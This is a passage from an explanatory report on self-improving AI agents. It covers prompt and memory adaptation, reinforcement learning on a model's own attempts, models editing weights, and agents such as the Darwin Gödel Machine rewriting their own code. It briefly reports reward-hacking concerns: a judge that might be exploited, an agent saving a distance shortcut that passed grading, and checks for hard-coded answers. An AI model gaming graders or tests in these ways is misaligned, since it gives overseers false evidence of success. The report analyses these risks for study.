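These gains are well below the headline figures, but the model and most of the tasks were different. GEPA was designed to use written explanations, but the grader gave it only a pass or fail. Meta-Harness used Gemini 3.6 Flash both to do the tasks and to write its edits, instead of having a stronger outside model write them.

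### Plasticity and stability

An average can hide an agent that learns each new task well and forgets the last one. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues measure plasticity, or how much the agent learns about a group during its block, and stability, or how little the other blocks harm it. Write $\mathrm{acc}_k(t)$ for the accuracy on group $k$ after $t$ training tasks. Suppose the group's block ends at $e_k$ and the whole stream ends at $T$. Plasticity is

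$$P_k = \mathrm{acc}_k(e_k) - \mathrm{acc}_k(0).$$

Harm can come after the block or before it. Forgetting is the loss between the end of the block and the end of the stream:

$$F_k = \max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{acc}_k(e_k) - \mathrm{acc}_k(T)\bigr).$$

Interference, $I_k$, is the average drop below the starting accuracy in tests before the group's own block begins, counting any rise as zero. Stability combines the two kinds of harm:

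$$S_k = -(I_k + F_k).$$

The best possible stability is therefore zero.

In the topic stream, the first database holds motor-racing results. Under GEPA, accuracy on it began at 52.5% and reached 60.0% after its own block, so $P = 7.5$. It fell to 56.0% after the second database and 50.5% after the third, so $F = 60.0 - 50.5 = 9.5$. No block came before it, so $I = 0$ and $S = -9.5$. The agent lost everything it had learned about this database and finished 2 points below where it started, though that difference is only eight of 400 attempts.

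Interference lowered accuracy on the third database, which holds medical records. Accuracy started at 43.2% and fell by 2.5 points after the first block and 3.5 after the second, before the agent had trained on any questions about that database. The average of the two drops is $I = 3.0$.

Across all four streams, GEPA had the highest plasticity, at 6.2 points, and the worst stability, at −4.3. ReasoningBank scored 3.3 for plasticity and −1.9 for stability, and Meta-Harness scored 2.2 and −2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, because the accuracy at the end of a block appears in both $P$ and $F$, so a score that is high by chance makes the agent appear both to learn more and to forget more. Another reason for the pattern is that an agent that learns nothing has little to forget.

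GEPA nevertheless had the largest mean gain at the end, so its extra learning outweighed its extra forgetting over streams of 100 to 200 tasks. That might not hold for a stream of several thousand tasks.

### How lessons interfere

The researchers also read what the agents had written, which gives stronger evidence of a conflict than the scores do. GEPA uses one prompt for every task. After two blocks of database questions in the compound stream, that prompt included instructions to explore the files and test commands before answering. In the next block, requests were missing details that the agent should have asked the user for. The database instructions encouraged it to look for them itself, and accuracy on these requests fell 6.8 points below the starting level.

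GEPA then rewrote the prompt for the new requests and condensed seven sections of database advice, totaling 3,386 characters, into one section of 1,034. By the end of the stream, the agent had lost its entire 4-point gain on the second database. It kept 6 of the 7 points it had gained on the first, even though advice about that database had shrunk from 100% of the prompt to about 15%. The length of the surviving advice was therefore a poor guide to how much of the gain remained.

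In the domain stream, GEPA added new sections instead of compressing the prompt, which grew from 4,372 to 7,621 characters without any measured forgetting. Nothing in the method guarantees this, however. Mixing the groups instead of presenting them in blocks cut GEPA's final gain in the compound stream from 5.8 points to 0.9, because the groups still competed for space in one prompt.

The worst conflicts arose between tasks that looked alike. In the workflow stream, the requests in the first block lacked details, while those in the second were nearly identical but had every detail supplied. GEPA raised the share of incomplete requests on which the agent asked for clarification to 29.8% after the first block. The second block penalised unnecessary questions, so GEPA rewrote the agent's instructions to act at once, and the share fell to 11.2%. The accuracy gain on incomplete requests dropped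 from 15.5 points to 2.5.

The instruction "Ask only if a required detail is missing" would suit both blocks, so they don't contradict each other. GEPA received only one kind of request at a time, so there was little reason to include the condition.

Keeping lessons separate avoids overwriting them, but the harness can still retrieve the wrong one. ReasoningBank showed no forgetting in the domain stream, where queries about science experiments look nothing like database questions. In the workflow stream, the embeddings of complete and incomplete requests were as similar across the two kinds as within each. By the end, the harness retrieved a lesson from complete requests for 52% of the incomplete ones, and accuracy on incomplete requests had fallen 8 points from its peak. The version of ReasoningBank in this study also always retrieved the nearest lesson, however distant, so the agent started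 each new kind of task with advice meant for a different one.

Meta-Harness tested edits before accepting them. In the topic and workflow streams, it rejected at least half, which kept it stable but kept it from learning much. Without this check, its stability in the workflow stream worsened from −0.5 to −5.5. But the check covered only the current group. In the compound stream, it accepted an edit that told the agent to act immediately. That instruction replaced the earlier rule about asking for details, and it did so in the prompt, memory and skill files at once.

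### Luck and task order

Eight attempts per test task reduce the effect of luck on a finished harness's scores, but they don't show how much the harness itself might differ if the agent learned from the same tasks again. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory three times each on three web-browsing benchmarks, using GPT-5-mini.

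The spread between runs was wider with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. On WebArena's code-hosting tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a wider spread makes sense because an early accident affects what the agent writes down, and those notes affect every later task.

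ReasoningBank's average gain on WebArena with GPT-5-mini was 1.5 points, from 54.8% to 56.3%, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.23$). One reason may be that this newer model had less to gain. On the 684 tasks from the original study, it scored 55.3% without memory, slightly above the 53.9% that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached with memory.

The order of the tasks mattered more. Benchmarks often list easy tasks first, probably because people wrote those first. In two of the task sets that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory passed about 75% of the earliest tasks but fewer than 40% of those after number 150. An agent working in this order collects sound lessons before it meets the hard cases. When the researchers shuffled WebArena's tasks, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory. ReasoningBank was less sensitive to task order on a second benchmark,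 VisualWebArena.

Some of the lessons show how memory could do harm. The agents repeatedly saved advice to call an API, a programming interface they couldn't reach because they had only a browser. They also saved advice to wait for a user's confirmation, though there was no user. When the map website failed to load, one agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest path over a sphere and ignores roads. The estimates were occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent saved the trick. The earlier in a run it did so, the more often it used the trick afterwards.

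Ye and colleagues then also gave the model that wrote the lessons the grading criteria, error messages from the browser, and a clear statement of what the agent could not do. In one shuffled order, this raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% scored without memory. Across the shuffled orders, it recovered 31% of the loss, and the rest remains unexplained.

### Do agents use what they save?

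A lesson can also fail because the model makes little use of it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by altering two kinds of agent memory, raw experience (the full record of an earlier attempt) and condensed experience (the short lessons a model extracts from that record). They emptied or scrambled each kind, or swapped it for material from an unrelated task, and checked whether performance changed.

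Damaging the raw records usually hurt performance, but damaging the condensed lessons often made little difference, even when the researchers replaced them with strings of symbols. ReasoningBank has only condensed lessons, so no raw records could have distracted the agent from them. Removing its lessons lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks, but corrupted or irrelevant lessons worked almost as well as the real ones. Some of ReasoningBank's benefit may therefore come from having a block of advice in the prompt, regardless of its content.

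The study suggests several reasons. Many lessons are too general to change anything. One lesson was to look up the exact name when search results were ambiguous, which a capable model would probably do anyway. The current task also influenced the output far more than the saved lessons did, according to a method that traces the influence of each part of the prompt. On some question-answering benchmarks, tampering with either kind of experience made little difference, apparently because the model already knew enough to answer.

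Lessons sometimes made an agent do worse. It failed some WebArena tasks with lessons that it had solved without them. For two Qwen3 models, between 61% and 87% of these failures happened because a lesson drew the agent away from its goal. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, premature conclusions were also common, and caused half of these failures on map tasks.

Agents may be following condensed lessons even when their success rate, the main measure, doesn't change, because an agent can act differently and succeed just as often. In the workflow stream, retrieving lessons from the wrong kind of request was associated with a loss of 8 points, which is hard to explain if the agent wasn't following them. Those lessons told the agent whether to ask or act, a choice that decided the outcome, while general advice about checking names rarely affects such a choice.

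Saving full records of past attempts isn't clearly better than saving summaries, because full records are long and include every wrong turn. Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank, which stores summaries, with Synapse, which retrieves past attempts in full. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 48.8% and Synapse 42.1%. An agent may learn less from a full record than from a good summary, even if it relies heavily on the record.

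### When a saved lesson helps

Saved experience is most useful when similar tasks come back. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Yusen Hu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, tested ACE on two benchmarks with agents that met each task only once. AppWorld has related tasks and recurring interfaces, which favour reuse. On Toolathlon, which is harder and more varied, ACE brought no consistent improvement over agents that did not adapt.

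Even when tasks are similar, a lesson may not help if it omits the condition under which it applies. The shop's note about `net_amt` names a column, so it is unlikely to affect a question about staff holidays. A note that read only "subtract refunds" would be riskier. GEPA and Meta-Harness finished below their starting accuracy only on the topic stream, where every task was a database question but each database had its own conventions.

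Hu also tried to make the optimiser, the part of ACE that updates the advice, learn from one task to the next. This is a small version of improving the update rule $f$ itself. Neither of the two designs reliably beat its ordinary counterpart. With a smaller model, one design produced a much longer playbook and did worse, so some of what it saved was probably clutter.

To find out why agents failed on Toolathlon, Hu had an automated system examine 74 tasks. It reported problems with the benchmark in all 74, and mistakes by the agent as well in 35 of them. Hu chose tasks that agents often failed, so the results don't show how common such problems are across the whole benchmark, but they do show that a failed score can be misleading. An agent that treats every failure as its own mistake will invent a lesson from it, then apply that lesson to tasks it could already do. The shop's agent avoided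 this because the analyst told it that the refunds were still in the total. If she had only marked the figure wrong, the agent might have blamed the dates.

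## What happens when a model is trained on its own attempts?

A model trained on its own graded attempts usually becomes much more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time. Researchers disagree about whether it also learns to do tasks it could never do before.

### From STaR to reinforcement learning

Most current methods descend from STaR, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published in 2022. It needs a large set of questions with known answers and a handful of examples that show the reasoning written out. Each round has four steps:

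1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The training program keeps the attempts that reached the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program shows it the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. If the new attempt reaches the answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint.
4. The program trains a fresh copy of the original model on everything it kept, and this copy writes the attempts for the next round.

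STaR uses hints because the model would otherwise learn nothing from questions it always fails. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, STaR scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions with hints and 68.8% without them. The same model trained to answer without any reasoning scored 60.0%. On grade-school maths, STaR scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for the model trained to answer without reasoning, and the hints made little difference.

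STaR keeps any reasoning that ends in the right answer, even if it got there by luck, and discards failed attempts. Reinforcement learning uses both successful and failed attempts, so the model also learns what to avoid.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a check that a program can run, such as comparing an answer with the known one or running unit tests. The name dates from 2024, and the method spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from a model that had only learned to predict text, and gave it no worked examples. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning appeared between the right markers. DeepSeek did not use a second model as a judge because R1-Zero might have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

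R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over the training run. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps without being shown how. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore started the released model's training with several thousand readable examples and added other kinds of training later.

### What one group of attempts teaches

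DeepSeek used GRPO, the same form of reinforcement learning that scored below GEPA's rewritten prompts on several benchmarks. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the group has mean reward $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$, the attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

Suppose the shop's agent tries the March revenue question eight times, and two of its queries subtract the refunds. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The training program then makes the tokens in the two good queries more likely and the tokens in the six bad ones less likely, in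 proportion to their advantages. A cap keeps a single update from changing any token's probability too much.

Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If one of the good queries also contained a pointless sorting step, training would encourage that step as well. Such accidents cancel out only over many groups.

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. The same is true when all eight succeed. Between these extremes, the size of the lesson depends on the mix:

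| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Sum over the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The last column is a rough measure of how strongly training on a group of attempts changes the model. For $G$ attempts, of which a share $p$ succeed, it equals $G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half succeed.

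The difference between tasks is bigger than it appears in the table, because very hard tasks rarely produce a mixed group. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, only 7.7% of its groups of eight will contain a success. Averaged over all its groups, the push is about 0.21, compared with 3.71 for a task that the model solves half the time. The second task therefore gives about 18 times as much push for the same amount of computation.

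DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups in which every attempt got the same result and keeps sampling until it has enough groups with mixed results. Adding this step to DAPO's other changes raised a 32-billion-weight model's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%.

Training tasks also stop being useful as the model improves. A model that solved a task half the time in January may always solve it by March, and then it learns nothing from further attempts. Developers need a steady supply of new tasks that match the model's current ability, and one way to get them is to have the model write them.

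### Models that set their own tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model both to set puzzles and to solve them. The model writes a short Python program with an input, and running the program gives the output. The model can then be given three kinds of puzzle: predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The Python interpreter checks the answers, so the model needs no questions or answers from people.

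The model gets a reward for each correct answer when it acts as the solver. When it acts as the task-setter, its reward is one minus the solver's success rate, except that it gets nothing if the solver always fails. A puzzle solved in one of eight attempts therefore earns the task-setter 0.875, and one solved in four of eight earns 0.5. This pushes the task-setter towards puzzles that the solver rarely gets right, which are somewhat harder than the ones the model learns most from under GRPO.

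The method raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 coding model by 5.0 points on code benchmarks and by 15.2 on maths, although it gave the model no maths problems to practise on. Larger models gained more. Across both kinds of benchmark, the gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-weight model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-weight one. Before this practice, however, the model had already been trained on a great deal of human code and mathematics.

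*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to maths questions that no interpreter can check. It makes two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the answers agree with the label, the Challenger's reward is

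$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

before a penalty for repeating similar questions. The reward is highest when half the Solver's answers agree. The Solver then trains on the questions of middling difficulty, and the two take turns improving.

After three rounds, a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model had gained 6.5 points on maths benchmarks and 7.5 on tests of general reasoning. Most of the maths gain came in the first round. Over the same rounds, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63%, according to checks with GPT-4o. The Challenger's questions had become harder, and a majority vote is less reliable on harder questions.

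By the third round, training rewarded a wrong answer on about 37 questions in every 100, and penalised the right answer if the Solver found it. This is more worrying than the random grading errors that reinforcement learning can tolerate, because these errors occur where most of the Solver's attempts share a mistake. *Absolute Zero* avoids the problem, but only by limiting training to puzzles whose answers can be checked by running Python.

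### A model that writes its own training data

Much of what an agent needs to learn doesn't come as a task with a checkable answer. For example, a shop's agent might need to learn a new refund policy, which is a page of text. Training the model on the page works surprisingly badly. A model can learn to continue a passage almost word for word and still fail to answer questions about it.

SEAL, a system built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2025, has the model rewrite the material first. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* compares this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which may contain restated facts, things that follow from them, or settings for the training run. SEAL has two loops:

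- In the inner loop, a training program fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
- In the outer loop, the model writes several self-edits for each passage, and the program trains it to produce more like the ones that led to the best answers.

The outer loop is essentially STaR applied to notes instead of reasoning. It improves how the model writes training data, and that writing step is part of the update rule $f$.

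The researchers tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The figures below are for one passage at a time.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and notes by the model before SEAL training | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and notes by the model after SEAL training | 47.0% |

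About half the gain came from writing notes at all, and the rest came from learning to write better ones. After this training, the small model's own notes helped it slightly more than notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

SEAL's other test used visual puzzles, and the self-edits chose how to vary the examples and how long to train. Self-edits succeeded 72.5% of the time after SEAL training, compared with 20% before it. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) and other press reports repeated the 72.5% figure. But there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that a good training set-up was known to solve.

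A more serious limitation for anyone who wants a model to keep learning is that applying one self-edit after another made the model worse at questions about earlier passages, which El Español reports as catastrophic forgetting. Each self-edit was rewarded based on questions about its own passage, so the training did not favour edits that preserved older knowledge. SEAL is also slow, because scoring one candidate self-edit means fine-tuning and testing the model, which took 30 to 45 seconds even at this size. It also needs questions with known answers to separate good notes from bad ones, so the shop would have to supply a set for its refund policy.

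### Editing the weights directly

In all these methods, a training program calculates how to change each weight. In November 2026, two groups instead had language models choose the new values.

Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published the first of these experiments as a blog post. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights. The small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens, and 85 of its first 96 test answers reached the 32,768-token limit. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report on a Chinese technology site, Astra could run Python code on the weights and run the small model up to 50 times on practice problems. Astra traced the repetition to a signal from two of the small model's layers and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

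The small model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and on GSM8K from 13.8% to 67.1%. The share of maths answers cut off at the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The same approach barely helped Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Takehi's team concluded that an edit can remove an obstacle to using an ability but may not be able to create the ability.

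Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reached a similar view in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They attribute the Qwen gain to ending the loops, and cite another critic's finding that the gain shrinks sharply when the model's output is sampled with different settings. They did reproduce a related result, in which Astra wrote the weights of a small game-playing network from scratch. That worked because a few simple rules are enough to play the game, and Astra could translate them into weights. When they asked for a network that reads handwritten digits, Astra's versions averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and ordinary training gave 97%.

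Astra was also repairing a different and far smaller model, so this was not self-improvement. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, led from the University of Illinois, in which a 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model edited itself. It had the same kind of failures as the small model. On one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times before reaching the token limit. In one session with a short limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of its answers reached the limit before they were finished, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct.

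In that session the model compared its internal state on 20 answers that finished and 20 that did not. The state is a long list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, and the average difference between the two groups gave a direction $u$ in that list. The model then changed two of the weight matrices in an early layer by the rule

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W,$$

which removes 5% of whatever the matrix $W$ contributes along $u$. The researchers had supplied the formula as a tool, but the model chose the direction, the layer and the 5%. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small gain that just passed a test of statistical significance.

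The larger gain, to 63.8%, came from an even simpler edit in a later set of eight sessions. The model added 0.5 to one setting in all its linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text. After this change, fewer answers reached the length limit before finishing.

Fan and colleagues correctly write that the accuracy of the model in use never fell over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so each submitted edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. The three submitted edits raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order. Three unrelated edits would come in increasing order by chance one time in six.

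The claim that this ability appears only in large models also needs qualifying. At the answer limit used for all four model sizes, the 27-billion-weight model withdrew its edit, so it did not improve itself either. Its successful edits came from sessions with a shorter limit, which made each test faster and left time for more tests.

A repair task gives a fairer comparison. The researchers made a copy of each model, overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, which left the copy unable to solve anything, and asked the undamaged model to fix it. The three smaller models failed completely. The largest found the damaged matrix, because one weight in it was 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values. The copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Capping that matrix alone would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, so the model's other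 changes lowered it.

*WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of editing, reports less favourable results. The models it covers lack the precision to patch a large language model without damaging other abilities. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a follow-up in which an agent edits itself between tasks, and each night's session starts from the agent produced by the previous session. This arrangement could allow gains to build up. The main reported success was again the removal of a bad habit that had wasted about a third of the agent's steps.

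### New ability, or more reliable old ability?

Stopping a model from repeating itself endlessly plainly releases ability it already had, but the effect of reinforcement learning is less obvious. Researchers usually test it by giving the model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@$k$, the share of a benchmark's problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If training only makes a model more reliable, the untrained model should catch up as $k$ grows.

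In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-weight model scored about 9 points higher before training than after it, given 128 attempts per problem. The original models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could.

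An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves problem A in 60% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training then raises its success rate on A to 95% and lowers its rate on B to zero.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over A and B, one attempt | 31% | 47.5% |
| Average over A and B, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

GRPO can easily cause this. Only 15% of groups of eight attempts at B would contain a success, so B rarely affects the weights, while updates from A and similar problems keep changing them.

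Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, or training on answers written by a stronger model, did let a model solve problems it could not solve before. This fits the view that training a model on its own attempts only draws out abilities it already has. Acikgoz and colleagues take the same view of their own method, which trains a model briefly and temporarily. They argue that self-improvement brings out hidden knowledge rather than creating new knowledge. A later experiment by Karan and Du (2025) also supports this view. Without further training, they sampled a 7-billion-weight model's answers in a way that favours those with the highest overall probability under the model. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 49.6% to 74.8%, not far below the 78.5% it reached with GRPO.

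One objection to Yue and colleagues is that a model with 256 attempts at a maths problem may simply guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found valid reasoning in most of them, and lucky guessing can't explain their results on code. Still, Wen and colleagues (2025) had another model grade the reasoning as well as the answer. By that stricter measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model outperformed the original on AIME problems at every number of attempts they tried.

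ProRL, from the chip company Nvidia (2025), objects instead that most such experiments stop too soon and use too narrow a range of tasks. The Nvidia team trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Training kept the model close to a reference model, which the team reset from time to time so that the model being trained could keep changing. On some logic puzzles, the original model failed every attempt, while the trained one often succeeded. Training tended to help more on types of task that the original model did worse on.

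ProRL's results conflict with the earlier ones less than the two titles suggest. On several maths benchmarks, where the original model was already fairly good, ProRL's model also improved little or did worse when given many attempts. The puzzles it learned to solve from scratch were of kinds the original had probably rarely seen. Whether that counts as new ability depends partly on whether the original lacked the reasoning or just didn't understand what the puzzles required.

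This is hard to settle with commercial models, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what they were trained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score at 128 attempts only when the practice problems were somewhat harder than anything in the first stage of training but still within reach. Easier problems improved only reliability, and much harder ones led to little learning. These results are what we would expect from the way group advantages are calculated.

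*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) suggests that the new ability might consist of combining skills the model already has. A model first learned a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, one at a time. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations then enabled it to combine more than two, which it had not practised. Neither reinforcement learning on single operations nor training on correct examples of the combined problems had this effect.

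For an agent, the line between reliability and ability is also less sharp than pass@$k$ suggests. If a job takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right half the time, it will finish about one job in a thousand. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will finish about 60% of jobs, even though it has learned no new steps.

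## Can an agent rewrite its own program?

An agent can rewrite the program around its model and become a much better coder. In the best-known experiment, an agent's success rate at fixing real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. There is weaker evidence that becoming a better coder also makes an agent better at producing the next improvement. Nearly all of these systems leave the model's weights unchanged.

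Notes, prompts and skills are part of a harness, and the rest is ordinary code. If the shop's agent keeps misreading columns, it could save a note about each one. It could also change its own program so that the harness looks up a column's definition before every query.

The argument for letting an agent make such changes has four premises:

1. An agent's performance depends on its code as well as its model.
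2. The agent can write code, including its own.
3. Tests can show whether a change helped.
4. An agent that becomes a better coder also becomes better at improving itself.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, an agent can search for a better version of itself. If premise 4 also holds, the search itself should improve as it goes on, which would make the self-improvement recursive.

### From proof to tests

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, requires more than premise 3 does. Its software begins with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its surroundings, and a goal such as the total reward it can expect. In his essay *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber explains that a part of the software called the proof searcher systematically generates pairs of a program and a proof until it finds a valid proof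 that using the program to rewrite the software would serve the goal better. The rewrite can even replace the proof searcher.

If the axioms are true, the machine never makes a change that is worse by its own goal. *Goedel Machines* points out that it also can't swap the goal for an easier one, because it would first have to prove that the swap is useful according to the present goal. But the machine also passes up every change that it can't prove is an improvement, even if it is one.

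Requiring proof that a change helps would rule out almost every change to a language-model agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests. The tool's effect depends on how the developer trained the model, and a tool that helps the agent in one set-up may confuse it in another. A proof would have to cover the behaviour of billions of weights. Practical systems therefore make the change and score the new version on a benchmark. This is feasible, but the score covers only the benchmark's tasks, and a bad change can score well by chance.

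An automatic test also does work that people once did. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could rewrite and try out. Ren and colleagues note that EURISKO's success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and removed bad rules by hand.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), an early version with a language model, came from a team led by Eric Zelikman, who also led the work on STaR. STOP starts with an improver, a short program that uses a model to improve other programs. Since the improver is itself a program, it can work on its own code:

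$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L).$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds and $L$ is the language model. The function $\hat{u}$ scores an improver by how much it improves solutions to other tasks. STOP thus assumes a form of premise 4, that a program good at improving solutions will also be good at improving itself. The improver had access to the code of its scoring function, and it produced substantial improvements less often when the researchers replaced that code with an English description.

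### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests agents only on coding, which makes the two skills in premise 4 more alike. An agent also has to code to edit its own program, so its score should give some idea of how well it can modify itself.

The system starts with one simple agent. In the main experiment, the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite a file, but only the whole file at once. The system then repeats five steps:

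1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. **Propose a change.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a feature request.
3. **Edit.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The result is the child.
4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents on SWE-bench go on to 200 tasks in total.
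5. **Keep or discard.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ working children, its weight in the draw is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}.$$

An archive of three agents shows the effect:

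| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A is the best coder, but the system has already built on A four times, so it is more likely to build on B next, and it could even choose C.

The system is less self-contained than its name suggests. A different model chooses what to change, using instructions that the researchers wrote and the agent can't edit. That model also gets the benchmark's official tests for the task the agent failed, although the agent doesn't get them while attempting it. The researchers checked the edits by hand and found none that hard-coded answers.

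### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Some shrinkage is normal when a system picks the best of many agents by their scores on a small set of tasks, because the winning score is usually partly due to luck.

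The useful edits were ones a human engineer might make. The agents learned to view part of a file and to replace one passage without rewriting the rest. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best, so some of the gain came from the generation-verification gap.

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent, so its improvements were evidently narrower.

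To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The initial agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version in which the initial agent writes every edit tests premise 4. It searches for better agents in the same way but never uses them as editors. It still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of the improvement required only a fixed editor, an archive and a benchmark. The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot are the evidence that better coders made better editors.

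One edit shows how that could happen. Agent 24 in the SWE-bench run gained the tool that replaces a single passage, and a large family of later agents descended from Agent 24. The tool makes it easier to change code without damaging the rest, whether the agent is repairing somebody else's project or editing its own files. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the initial agent did all the editing.

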